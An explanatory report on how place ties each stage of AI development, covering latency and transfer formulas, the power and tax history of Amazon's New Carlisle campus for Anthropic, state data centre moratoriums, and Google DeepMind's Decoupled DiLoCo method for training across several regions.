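# Which stages of AI development are tied to a place and which can move

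## The stages of AI development and what ties work to a place

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, produce the weights in one set of data centres, test the model, and then run copies of it for customers in many countries. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parts of this work are much easier to move than others, which affects how much any one government can do about them. Answers can reach users from another continent with a delay that few people notice, but a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city cannot practically be moved.

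### From stored data to answers

Most of the work in AI development falls into five stages. A model passes through them in roughly this order, though developers go back and forth, and storage continues throughout the others.

- Data storage takes in text, images, code and customers' records, produces copies that other machines can read, and uses almost no computing.
- Training takes in stored data and produces weights, and for a frontier model it needs something like 10^26 arithmetic operations, often fewer.
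- Fine-tuning takes in finished weights and a smaller set of examples from one task, language or customer, and produces an adapted model for a small fraction of the original computing.
- Evaluation takes in a model and a set of tests, produces scores and judgements about its abilities, behaviour and risks, and uses perhaps several per cent of a project's computing.
- Inference takes in a request and produces an answer, with very little computing each time but an enormous amount over a year of users.

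The training figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes the later phases of training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI, a research group that studies how much computing AI companies use, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

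The figure for evaluation is less certain. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that periodic checks during training took over 7% of the computing for the speech model Moshi. That is only one research model, and tests that outsiders run after training would add to the figure.

Inference has grown to rival research and training combined in its use of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing in 2025 at roughly half inference and half research and training. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training that year.

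The final run that produces a released model is also a small part of what training costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6% of research and development computing at OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The location of a famous training run is therefore weak evidence of where most of a developer's computing happens.

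### Why training is no longer one kind of work

The first and largest phase of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts many tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan says this is the phase that teaches models to write code, solve science problems and behave as assistants.

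The model writes its attempts by inference, the same operation that serves customers. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report from Prime Intellect, describes the training loop. One group of chips uses the current weights to write answers to a batch of tasks. A second group uses those answers to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to the weights. It then updates the weights and sends them back to the first group, and the loop repeats.

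In the simplest version, the answer-writing chips sit idle until θ₁ arrives. INTELLECT-3's software lets them carry on with θ₀ in the meantime, but training then uses answers that a slightly outdated model wrote. The training software in *Miles v0.1* (2026) takes this idea further. The answer-writing chips pause only to install new weights, and the software will not start in this mode if training and answer-writing share chips.

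In reinforcement learning, inference often takes more hardware than updating the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 20 server nodes for writing answers and 8 for updating weights when training a model with 32 billion weights. Scoring the answers can need its own hardware too. Every reinforcement learning stage for the Thomson 1 models had 32 extra chips reserved for the AI judge that graded answers, and *Thomson* (2026) counts those chips as training compute under the European Union's hardware-based method.

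The best share of computing to devote to this phase is still unsettled. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that it rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so the upward trend is better evidence about frontier models than the percentages are.

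One of the two groups of chips sends text to the other, which sends back a file of weights. Whether the groups could be in different cities depends on how long this exchange takes.

### Latency, and two formulas

Latency is the delay between sending a signal or request and getting the response. Light in glass sets its floor. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the one-way delay as the length of the fibre route divided by c/n, where c is the speed of light in a vacuum and n, about 1.468, is the factor by which glass slows it. That works out at 4.9 microseconds per kilometre, which engineers round to 5:

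one-way delay in microseconds ≈ 5 × route length in kilometres

A 6,000 km cable, about what London to New York needs, gives 30,000 microseconds, or 30 milliseconds, each way and 60 there and back. Better chips and cleverer software can't reduce it. It is easy to mix up the one-way and the round-trip figure. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), for example, says that training machines which tolerate 1 millisecond of delay must stand within roughly 100 km of each other, and this is right only if the millisecond covers both directions. (Splitting one training run between sites is hard for this reason; the simulation in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) puts the best separation at 10 to 100 km.)

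The second formula is for moving a file:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ bandwidth in bits per second

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. *MatchRDMA* (2026) simulates two data centres joined by 16 links of 100 gigabits per second, or 1.6 × 10^12 bits per second in all. At that speed, the whole model transfers in 5 seconds. On a more ordinary connection of 10 gigabits per second, it takes a little over 13 minutes. Real transfers are slower, partly because some network protocols wait for acknowledgements before sending more data, and those waits get longer with distance.

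Olmo 3's developers report that generating a batch of answers takes 1,000 seconds. A 32-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight would take about 51 seconds to send over the 10-gigabit link, and a third of a second over the faster one. The answer-writing half of reinforcement learning could therefore run in another country without losing much time, if the software lets both halves work at once. This is a rough estimate, and the systems described above use separate chips for the two halves, but not necessarily separate buildings.

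For inference, distance matters less than people tend to assume, up to a point. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, break the wait for an answer into four parts:

total latency = user to service + m × (service to model) + queue + execution

Here m is the number of round trips between the service that handles the request and the chips that run the model. With m = 1, a round trip across the Atlantic adds 60 milliseconds to an answer that may take seconds to generate. If the model has to query a database on the user's side 50 times, the round trips add 3 seconds.

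Waiting for a busy chip can delay an answer more than sending the request overseas. Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, sent short requests from seven Amazon cloud regions to a small Claude model in six, and timed the first piece of each answer. They collected over 900,000 samples in August 2025 and January 2026. The typical request was fastest when it stayed in its own region. Among the slowest 5%, requests from three busy regions would have been faster on another continent. They could not see inside Amazon's service, but the network delays they measured were steady, which points to crowded chips as the cause of the slow responses.

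### The other four ties

Data residency is a legal or contractual requirement that data be stored, and sometimes processed, in a stated place. A developer can accept slower answers in return for cheaper power, but mostly cannot make a similar trade with residency. In Luo and Yang's model, the law either allows a site or rules it out (1 or 0) before prices are taken into account. The requirement applies to the data, but it also limits where the computing that reads them can be done, so fine-tuning on a hospital's records is much more exposed than pretraining on public web text.

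Siting means choosing where to build a data centre, mainly based on where power is available. OpenAI reports that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million American homes. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that securing power and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, even though the country is among the fastest in the world at it. Some developers build their own power plants beside the data centre to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but then they have to wait for gas turbines.

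Talent, the skilled people who design and run the work, is harder to measure. Engineers can operate chips on another continent over a network, so they don't have to live near the machines. The work is still tied to where they live, and governments can stop them leaving. They also carry knowledge that took a great deal of computing to acquire. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest, someone who already knows can repeat the result for much less. Denain and Wu's data only partly support this, since MiniMax's spending looks like that of a company catching up cheaply and Z.ai's doesn't.

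The fifth tie is access to advanced chips. Neither power nor talent is much use to a developer without them, and governments control their export. Developers can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Renting also makes remote access possible, which means using chips in another country over a network without importing them. But the best chips are in few places. When Martin and Dogar mapped Amazon's model service, only three of its 30 regions supported Claude Opus 4.1, then a top model, while the smaller Claude Haiku was available in far more.

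### What makes work sticky

Work is sticky when it is costly or slow to move to another jurisdiction. Stickiness can be measured in time or in money, and the two measures can give different results. A developer can sometimes move faster by renting chips at a high price, but no amount of money will get a grid connection built by next week.

It also matters whether the developer is moving existing work or placing new work. Brookings describes training runs as far less location-dependent than inference, but also warns that training clusters are "costly and slow to reconstitute" and that host countries gain a hold over American companies as a result. Both can be true. Before construction, a developer can place a future training run in any country with power and chips, because no users are waiting for responses. Once the campus is built, the run depends on it. By the transfer formula, the weights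 could be moved in seconds or minutes, but the run would need an equally large cluster elsewhere to continue, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that pretraining takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations.

Inference is nearly the reverse. Each new request is a fresh placement decision, and a service can send it to any permitted site that has a copy of the model and room to run it. Conversations already under way are a little stickier. Luo and Yang list four costs of switching regions:

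- transferring or replaying the state of the task
- losing the cache, the model's working memory of the conversation, which the new site must rebuild by reading everything again
- network charges
- copying the model or the documents it searches

For a single question these come to almost nothing. For a long session with tools they can wipe out the saving from cheaper electricity.

### Leverage and the cost of leaving

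Leverage is a government's ability to change what a developer does. It is limited by what it would cost the developer to leave or do without that jurisdiction. A developer that considers only money will obey if obeying costs less than leaving.

Suppose a developer has built a data centre campus abroad, and replacing it elsewhere would cost $4 billion, including the lost time. The host state introduces inspections and local hiring rules that cost the developer $1 billion over the life of the site, and the developer pays. If the government then adds a tax worth $3.5 billion, the total rises to $4.5 billion and leaving becomes cheaper. The $4 billion limit applies to the sum of the government's demands, so each early demand reduces how much it can ask for later.

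Before construction, the next-best country would have cost only $200 million more, so the same $1 billion of rules would have sent the campus there. Nothing about the government changed in between, but the cost of leaving rose twentyfold once the buildings were up. A developer that expects this has reason to ask for guarantees before building, or to split its campuses between two hosts.

A country with no data centres can also have leverage. If its customers would bring the developer $300 million in profit, it can impose up to $300 million in costs before the developer is better off leaving the market. The home state, where the company has its headquarters, has power over the staff and the company itself, which are harder to replace than a building, though people disagree about how much leverage this gives it. All these figures are upper limits. A government may settle for much less, because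 it loses tax revenue, jobs or a useful service when a developer leaves, and because it has to be able to check that the developer complied.

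## The New Carlisle campus in Indiana and the power that training needs

Amazon has built a data centre campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, a small town in northern Indiana. Anthropic rents the computing power. The site went from cornfield to more than a gigawatt of power in under three years, and it would be very hard to replace.

### How the campus came to Indiana

Amazon started looking for AI sites a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it approached electricity companies first. *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* (Weise and Metz, New York Times, 2025) reports that a subsidiary of American Electric Power suggested farmland zoned for industry about 15 miles west of South Bend. More than a dozen Amazon employees had visited by the end of May 2023. General Motors and Samsung were already committed to a $3.6 billion battery plant nearby,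 which showed Amazon that the county could handle a deal of this size, according to Indiana Public Radio's *Amazon company behind $11 billion St. Joseph County project, Gov. Holcomb announces*. Amazon owned the land by early 2024.

Indiana exempted the campus's equipment and electricity from sales tax, for 50 years on eligible investments, and offered nearly $150 million in other incentives. In August 2024, St. Joseph County halved the property tax on 870 acres for ten years and added an 85% exemption for the equipment inside the buildings, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. The county's development director, Bill Schalliol, put the net saving at $1.9 billion and said Amazon would still pay more than $722 million over 35 years.

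Weise and Metz report much larger sums. They give up to $4 billion from the county and cite an estimate by the Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, that the sales tax break is worth about $4 billion. Part of the gap may come from the campus's growth, since the county's deal was for 16 buildings and Amazon later planned almost twice as many.

The county council approved the package by 7 votes to 2. Amy Drake, who voted against it, said the project "would happen most likely anyway", because Amazon already had eight building permits and structures were going up. Because construction had started, the county could probably have asked for more than it could a year earlier.

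Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reconstructs the building work from satellite images, permits and press reports:

| Date | Stage | IT power (MW) | Estimated cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 | – |
| June 2025 | Buildings 1–7 running | 398 | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | Buildings 8–11 running | 626 | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | Buildings 12–16 running | 910 | $34.5 billion |
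| October 2026 | Buildings 17–18 running | 1,037 | $39.3 billion |
| March 2028 (projected) | Buildings 19–32 running | 1,925 | $72.9 billion |

IT power excludes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI usually adds about 20% for these at Amazon sites, which puts the whole campus past 1 gigawatt around March 2026, about 25 months after construction began. That is in the middle of the range for big American campuses, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives as 1 to 3.6 years. Amazon had four general contractors working at once.

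The cost column uses a flat rule from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, not Amazon's accounts. The rule assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. It puts construction of the first 16 buildings at $10.9 billion. Amazon promised $11 billion for 16 buildings in its tax deal, so that amount may have covered the buildings but not most of the chips in them.

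The split also affects how hard the campus would be to move. About two thirds of the money is in machines that Amazon could move with great difficulty, while the rest is in things that can't be moved and take the longest to rebuild.

### The largest sites, and how sure the ranking is

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first on 6 November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, to 1,246 MW. New Carlisle is now second by power and third by computing. The table measures computing in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed.

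| Site and owner of the chips | Country | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | United States | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | United States | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | United States | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | United States | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | United States | 636 | 769,000 |
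| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | China | 170 | 81,000 |

The Chinese site is included for comparison and does not rank sixth in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 351 MW for it in 2028. By then Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should be the largest, at 2,263 MW, followed by New Carlisle and three more American sites. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so rankings like this go out of date quickly.

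Epoch AI estimates that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, which includes the estimates for both Colossus 2 and Abilene. The estimate that the campus has passed 1,000 MW also relies on a rule of thumb. The latest satellite image, from June 2026, shows buildings 17 and 18 with roofs on but unfinished equipment around them, and Epoch AI assumes that they were running by October.

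Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are American. It covers 99, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power between them, and estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. To offset the tilt it accepts smaller sites abroad than at home. A missing gigawatt campus is less likely than a missing 80 MW one, so the finding that the five largest are all in the United States is much firmer than any count of sites by country. (New Carlisle has none of the large outdoor cooling units that Epoch AI usually looks for, but 18 buildings, each larger than a football stadium, are not easy to overlook.)

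### Why power decides the site

At full size, the New Carlisle campus will draw about 2.2 gigawatts, including cooling. Before Amazon and the other big cloud companies arrived, no customer of the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, used even 150 megawatts. The utility's peak demand in Indiana was about 2.8 gigawatts in 2024, and its parent, American Electric Power, told regulators to expect more than 7 gigawatts by around 2030. Amazon's campus accounts for about half of the increase.

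No utility has that much power to spare, so a developer asking for a connection joins a queue while the utility works out which lines, substations and power plants it must add. New plants and lines take considerably longer to build than the data centre does. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute, a research centre in Washington, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay around 20% of planned data centre projects.

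Transformers, which lower the voltage of a transmission line to a level a campus can use, are a separate bottleneck. Imports met 71% of American demand for large transformers in 2023, and AGSI warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait for them.

In 2025 Indiana lawmakers tried to shorten the state's queue by creating a fast-track process for utilities with rapidly growing demand. Burke (2026) reports that regulators approved Indiana Michigan Power's plan under this process in January 2026. The plan mixes gas, wind, solar, batteries and purchased power. Nine months earlier the utility had expected gas to supply about three quarters of the new power.

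The dispute was over who pays. Earthjustice's *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan*, written from the objectors' side, argues that the utility's proposal failed to assign the data centres 80% of the cost, the share that the legislature and the governor had promised. A separate settlement, which regulators approved in February 2025, according to Utility Dive, sets the terms on which very large customers can connect and is meant to protect the utility financially. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed it. Indiana Michigan Power needs some such protection because it becomes tied to the place too, and would still have to pay for the plants and lines if Amazon left.

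To power Colossus 2 quickly, SpaceXAI installed its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so much of the power for its chips comes from another state. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. Land clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site had an estimated 946 MW of IT power. New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses along with Colossus 2, needed more than two years to reach about the same level. The comparison slightly overstates how much time the turbines saved, because Colossus 2 started next to an existing building.

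Building on old industrial land can also shorten the wait. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI's planned data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, is on the site of a Foxconn plant that already has a substation, and will probably draw grid power through it.

### Local resistance

People near New Carlisle complained about traffic, noise, a 10-acre wetland that Amazon wanted to build on, and above all water. To lay cables and pipes in wet ground, Amazon asked for permission to pump out 2.2 million gallons an hour for 730 days, and state officials began investigating whether the pumping had dried up neighbours' wells. Running the campus takes far less water. ABC57's *Amazon details water and energy usage at New Carlisle data center* reports that Amazon told the county's water board in October 2026 that the site uses 35 to 40 gallons a minute, which was lower than board members had expected.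 The pumping request was for almost a thousand times that rate, so the worst of this campus's water problem may have come with construction.

Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their local area. An Annenberg Public Policy Center poll from June and July 2026 found that local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. Opponents included nearly 70% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans, 53% of independents and 70% of people under 30. Most of the people polled have probably never had a data centre proposed near them, so the polls are better evidence of what politicians will hear than of what would happen at a particular planning meeting.

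State legislators have responded to discontent over data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) compares two batches of American data centre bills from a year apart. About 32% of the earlier bills created or increased incentives, against 11% of the later ones. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group and counted proposals, not laws, but the way he sorted them is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

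New York has gone furthest in restricting data centres. In June 2026 its legislature passed a one-year halt on permits, together with measures to protect households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul used an executive order to impose the country's first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. In early December the legislature's stricter bill had still not reached her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

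Elsewhere the picture was mixed:

- In Virginia, which has seven of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, lawmakers proposed moratoriums in October, as Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026) reports.
- Washington's governor backed tighter regulation in early December while campaigners pressed for a moratorium, according to Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*.
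- One Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July.
- Lordstown banned any future data centres.

By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) says most of these measures are pauses while officials write standards, and points out that companies find hundreds of local governments harder to lobby than a few statehouses.

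A pause in one state delays a developer that hasn't started building and may leave it with a worse site. Industry advocates seem to worry more about other states copying the pause. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, report a fear that New York would embolden Democrats across the country. Construction continues in Indiana, where Amazon broke ground on another campus, a $7 billion project in Wheatfield, in November 2026. Amazon has turned to a second utility for its further sites in the state, and Yussman (2026) calculates that this will nearly double the utility's total load and generating capacity. Some developers are also looking abroad, mainly to the Gulf.

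If pauses spread to most states with spare power, existing campuses with room to grow would become much more valuable, and so would the consent of their host counties.

### Does a training run need a gigawatt?

Kaplan's figure for most of the Claude models released in 2026, fewer than 10^26 operations, makes it possible to check. The number of chips needed is

chips = operations ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × seconds)

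Take 10^15 operations per second for each chip, about what an H100 manages in 16-bit arithmetic. Assume that the chips achieve 30% of that on average, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 38,600 chips

or about 39,000. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which is 1.25 per chip, and Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for the other computing equipment:

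38,600 × 1.25 kW × 1.14 ≈ 55 MW

That is about a twentieth of New Carlisle's capacity. If the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI believes they do in most frontier runs, they are about twice as fast and the figure halves.

Fewer sites can host a training run if it is larger or has to finish sooner. A run of 10^27 operations, ten times the original, would need about 550 MW for 100 days, and very few existing sites could supply that. Finishing the original run in 10 days would take about the same power. Developers have good reason to want shorter runs, because waiting three months to test an idea slows their work. On the same assumptions, the whole New Carlisle campus could do 10^26 operations in about five days, although keeping 18 buildings of chips equally busy on one job would be hard.

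An earlier Epoch AI forecast has single training runs growing far beyond this, from over 100 MW for the largest at the time to between 4 and 16 GW by 2030, assuming training compute keeps growing four- or fivefold a year. Kaplan's post is some evidence against that pace, since he also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. But he was describing only Anthropic, and he said "most" models, so a few could be much larger.

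### What fills the rest

If Anthropic divided New Carlisle the way OpenAI seems to divide its computing, half, or about 520 MW, would go to inference. Final training runs, at 9.6% of the other half, would take 50 MW, and the remaining 470 MW or so would go to experiments and other research. The 50 MW is close to the 55 MW worked out above by a separate method, though some of that agreement is luck, because the shares come from another company and from different years.

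Much of the experimental share is probably reinforcement learning. Kaplan's total leaves out the trial runs that came before a released model, and much of the work in each trial run is inference, which the chips serving customers could also do. Prasad Kalyanaraman, an Amazon vice president, told Weise and Metz that a campus of this size would be inefficient if Amazon used it only for training, and that the site could serve customers instead if training needed less computing in future. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, stressed its use for training: "If you want to do one big run, you can do it."

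Inference and small experiments divide easily among sites, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus. A single gigawatt site adds speed and the option of a very large run. A run of 10^26 operations could be done almost anywhere with 55 MW and enough chips. On paper, Huawei's Horinger site has about twice the computing power that such a run needs, though 30% utilisation may be harder to reach with Huawei's chips. A state that refuses a gigawatt campus would therefore slow a developer's research and its service to customers considerably, but would be unlikely to stop it from training any one model of this size.

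## Decoupled DiLoCo and training one model across several regions

A developer that can't find enough power in one place can try to train a single model on chips at several sites. One way is to change the training method so that the sites exchange far less data, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026. The other is to keep the usual method and lay very large fibre links between the sites.

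### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

The usual method for spreading pretraining over many chips is data-parallel training. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, and every step has four parts:

1. Each group reads a different share of the next batch of text.
2. It computes a gradient from that share, with one number for every weight in the model.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
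4. Every group changes its weights by the same average, so the copies stay identical.

With M groups, θ for the weights, g for each group's gradient and η for the size of the step, this comes to

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) ÷ M

Real training software also uses earlier gradients. Within a group, developers usually split the model itself among the chips. That requires much faster links, so they send this traffic over the fastest connections in the building, as *Agora* (2026) explains.

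Distance affects the third part, the exchange. The delay in the fibre is small, about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km, and the amount of data is the larger problem. A model with 12 billion weights has a gradient of 192 gigabits at 16 bits per number, which takes 38 seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) and 96 seconds at 2 Gbps. If the computing for one step takes a few seconds, the chips are idle most of the time.

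When chips work in lockstep, one broken chip can also stop all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to figures cited in *Agora*. A run spread over several sites has more equipment that can fail, including the links between them.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication. In the original version, from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only then compares notes with the others. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, call each of these sites or clusters a learner. After H local steps, learner m works out how far its weights have moved:

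Δ_m = θ_m(before the H steps) − θ_m(after the H steps)

This difference is the outer gradient. The software averages the outer gradients of all M learners and treats the result as if it were an ordinary gradient:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

θ(new) = OuterOpt(θ(before), Δ)

Suppose one weight starts at 0.500, and two learners finish their local steps with 0.480 and 0.492. Their outer gradients are 0.020 and 0.008, with a mean of 0.014. Subtracting the mean from 0.500 gives 0.486, the average of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser, OuterOpt, also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives much better models than plain averaging.

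With H = 100, the learners send a hundredth as much data in total. They still send the whole model at once at each exchange, so the link needs just as much peak bandwidth. In a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, the learners exchange fragments of the model at different steps, but they still have to keep pace with one another.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. A central synchroniser, which the developers call the syncer, keeps the main copy of the weights, and the learners exchange updates only with it. In Google's experiments the model has 24 fragments, and one falls due at each step, so each fragment has its turn every 24 steps. A round goes like this:

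1. Every learner trains on its own data without stopping. After each step it sends the syncer a short message that counts the steps it has taken and the tokens (pieces of text) it has processed.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. The usual quorum is one. It then allows a short grace period for others to arrive.
3. The syncer fetches the fragment that is due from each learner that reported, and leaves out the rest.
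4. It merges these copies, applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own version and carry on.

The merge gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. The weight is the number of tokens multiplied by the tokens per step. A learner that stalls briefly picks up the updates it missed when it returns, while one that has been away longer first copies the current state from a healthy learner.

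Merging is difficult because the outer gradients of different learners point in almost perpendicular directions. The average of eight such gradients is only about 35% as long as each one (1 ÷ √8), so each update would change the model too little. Google's software therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. This made little difference with 8 learners but a large difference with 16.

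The grace period turned out to matter a great deal. Google trained a model with 2 billion weights on two types of its own AI chips, TPUs, with learners of different speeds:

| Rule for the syncer | Share of time the chips did useful work | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Go ahead with 1, no grace period | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Go ahead with 1, after a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

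Without the grace period, the syncer often merged an update from only one learner, and the model became much worse at reading images. The grace period wastes no computing time, because the learners keep training while the syncer waits.

### What Google tested

In the long-distance experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four parts of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The connections carried 2 to 5 Gbps, which Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), describes as relatively achievable with existing internet links between data centres. The run went at about the same speed as one with all eight learners in one place, because each exchange took less time than a step of computing and the chips didn't have to wait.

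Ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The developers call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large data-parallel run across sites would reserve extra bandwidth in advance, and they did not. The experiment is good evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo works over low-bandwidth links, but weak evidence about how the two methods would compare on links built for multi-site training.

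The announcement also says that data-parallel training needs 198 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo only 0.84. Those figures come from a simulation of a model with 5 billion weights at eight data centres, and they are the bandwidths at which chips would spend 95% of their time computing. They also combine two changes, since the lower figure assumes that the updates use 4 bits per number instead of 16. In Gbps, the simulation gives:

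| Length of a step | Data-parallel | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The method cuts communication by a factor of about 60, and sending shorter numbers cuts it by another factor of four. Four bits per number seems to be about the limit. On a model with 2 billion weights, 4 bits raised the error on unseen text by only 0.09%, while 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%.

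The announcement's comparison for hardware failures is similarly generous to Decoupled DiLoCo. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, a chip fails about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 27% for data-parallel training. But the 27% is for software that can't continue with fewer chips after a failure. Data-parallel software that can continue with fewer chips reached 58%.

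Models trained with the two methods scored about the same. The table gives average scores on seven text tests and seven vision tests, without hardware failures:

| Weights and training text | Text: data-parallel | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision: data-parallel | Vision: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
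| 9 billion, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The vision scores are slightly lower at all three sizes, which might reflect a small but real loss in quality. The loss seems to fade with longer training. When the 2-billion model was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, the Decoupled DiLoCo version scored higher on both averages. Google published no scores for the 12-billion model, so the evidence on quality comes from different models than the evidence on distance.

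### How far this is from frontier size

Frontier models have trillions of weights, and the largest one here has 12 billion. The gap in training compute is also large. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations. Google's most heavily trained model with published scores had 5 billion weights and was trained on the same number of tokens, so it took about 3 × 10^22 operations. A run of 10^26 operations is more than 3,000 times larger.

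Bandwidth needs grow with the model. If they grow in proportion to the number of weights, training a trillion-weight model across eight sites with five-second steps would need about 34 Gbps with Decoupled DiLoCo at 4 bits, or 8,000 Gbps with data-parallel training. Google used less than 34 Gbps in its experiment, but a large company could easily arrange that much. It is much less certain that the model's quality would hold up at that size.

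Results from the second half of 2026 are mixed. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a DiLoCo run across three supercomputers with different hardware and job queues. After 20,000 steps, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, was 34.7, against 28.2 for the same training in one place. That is a much bigger drop in quality than Google's. The model was small, and the sites went as many as 1,000 local steps between exchanges, which may explain part of the gap. The developers call the value of training across sites "operational rather than competitive", since it let them combine small amounts of computing time on three machines into one run.

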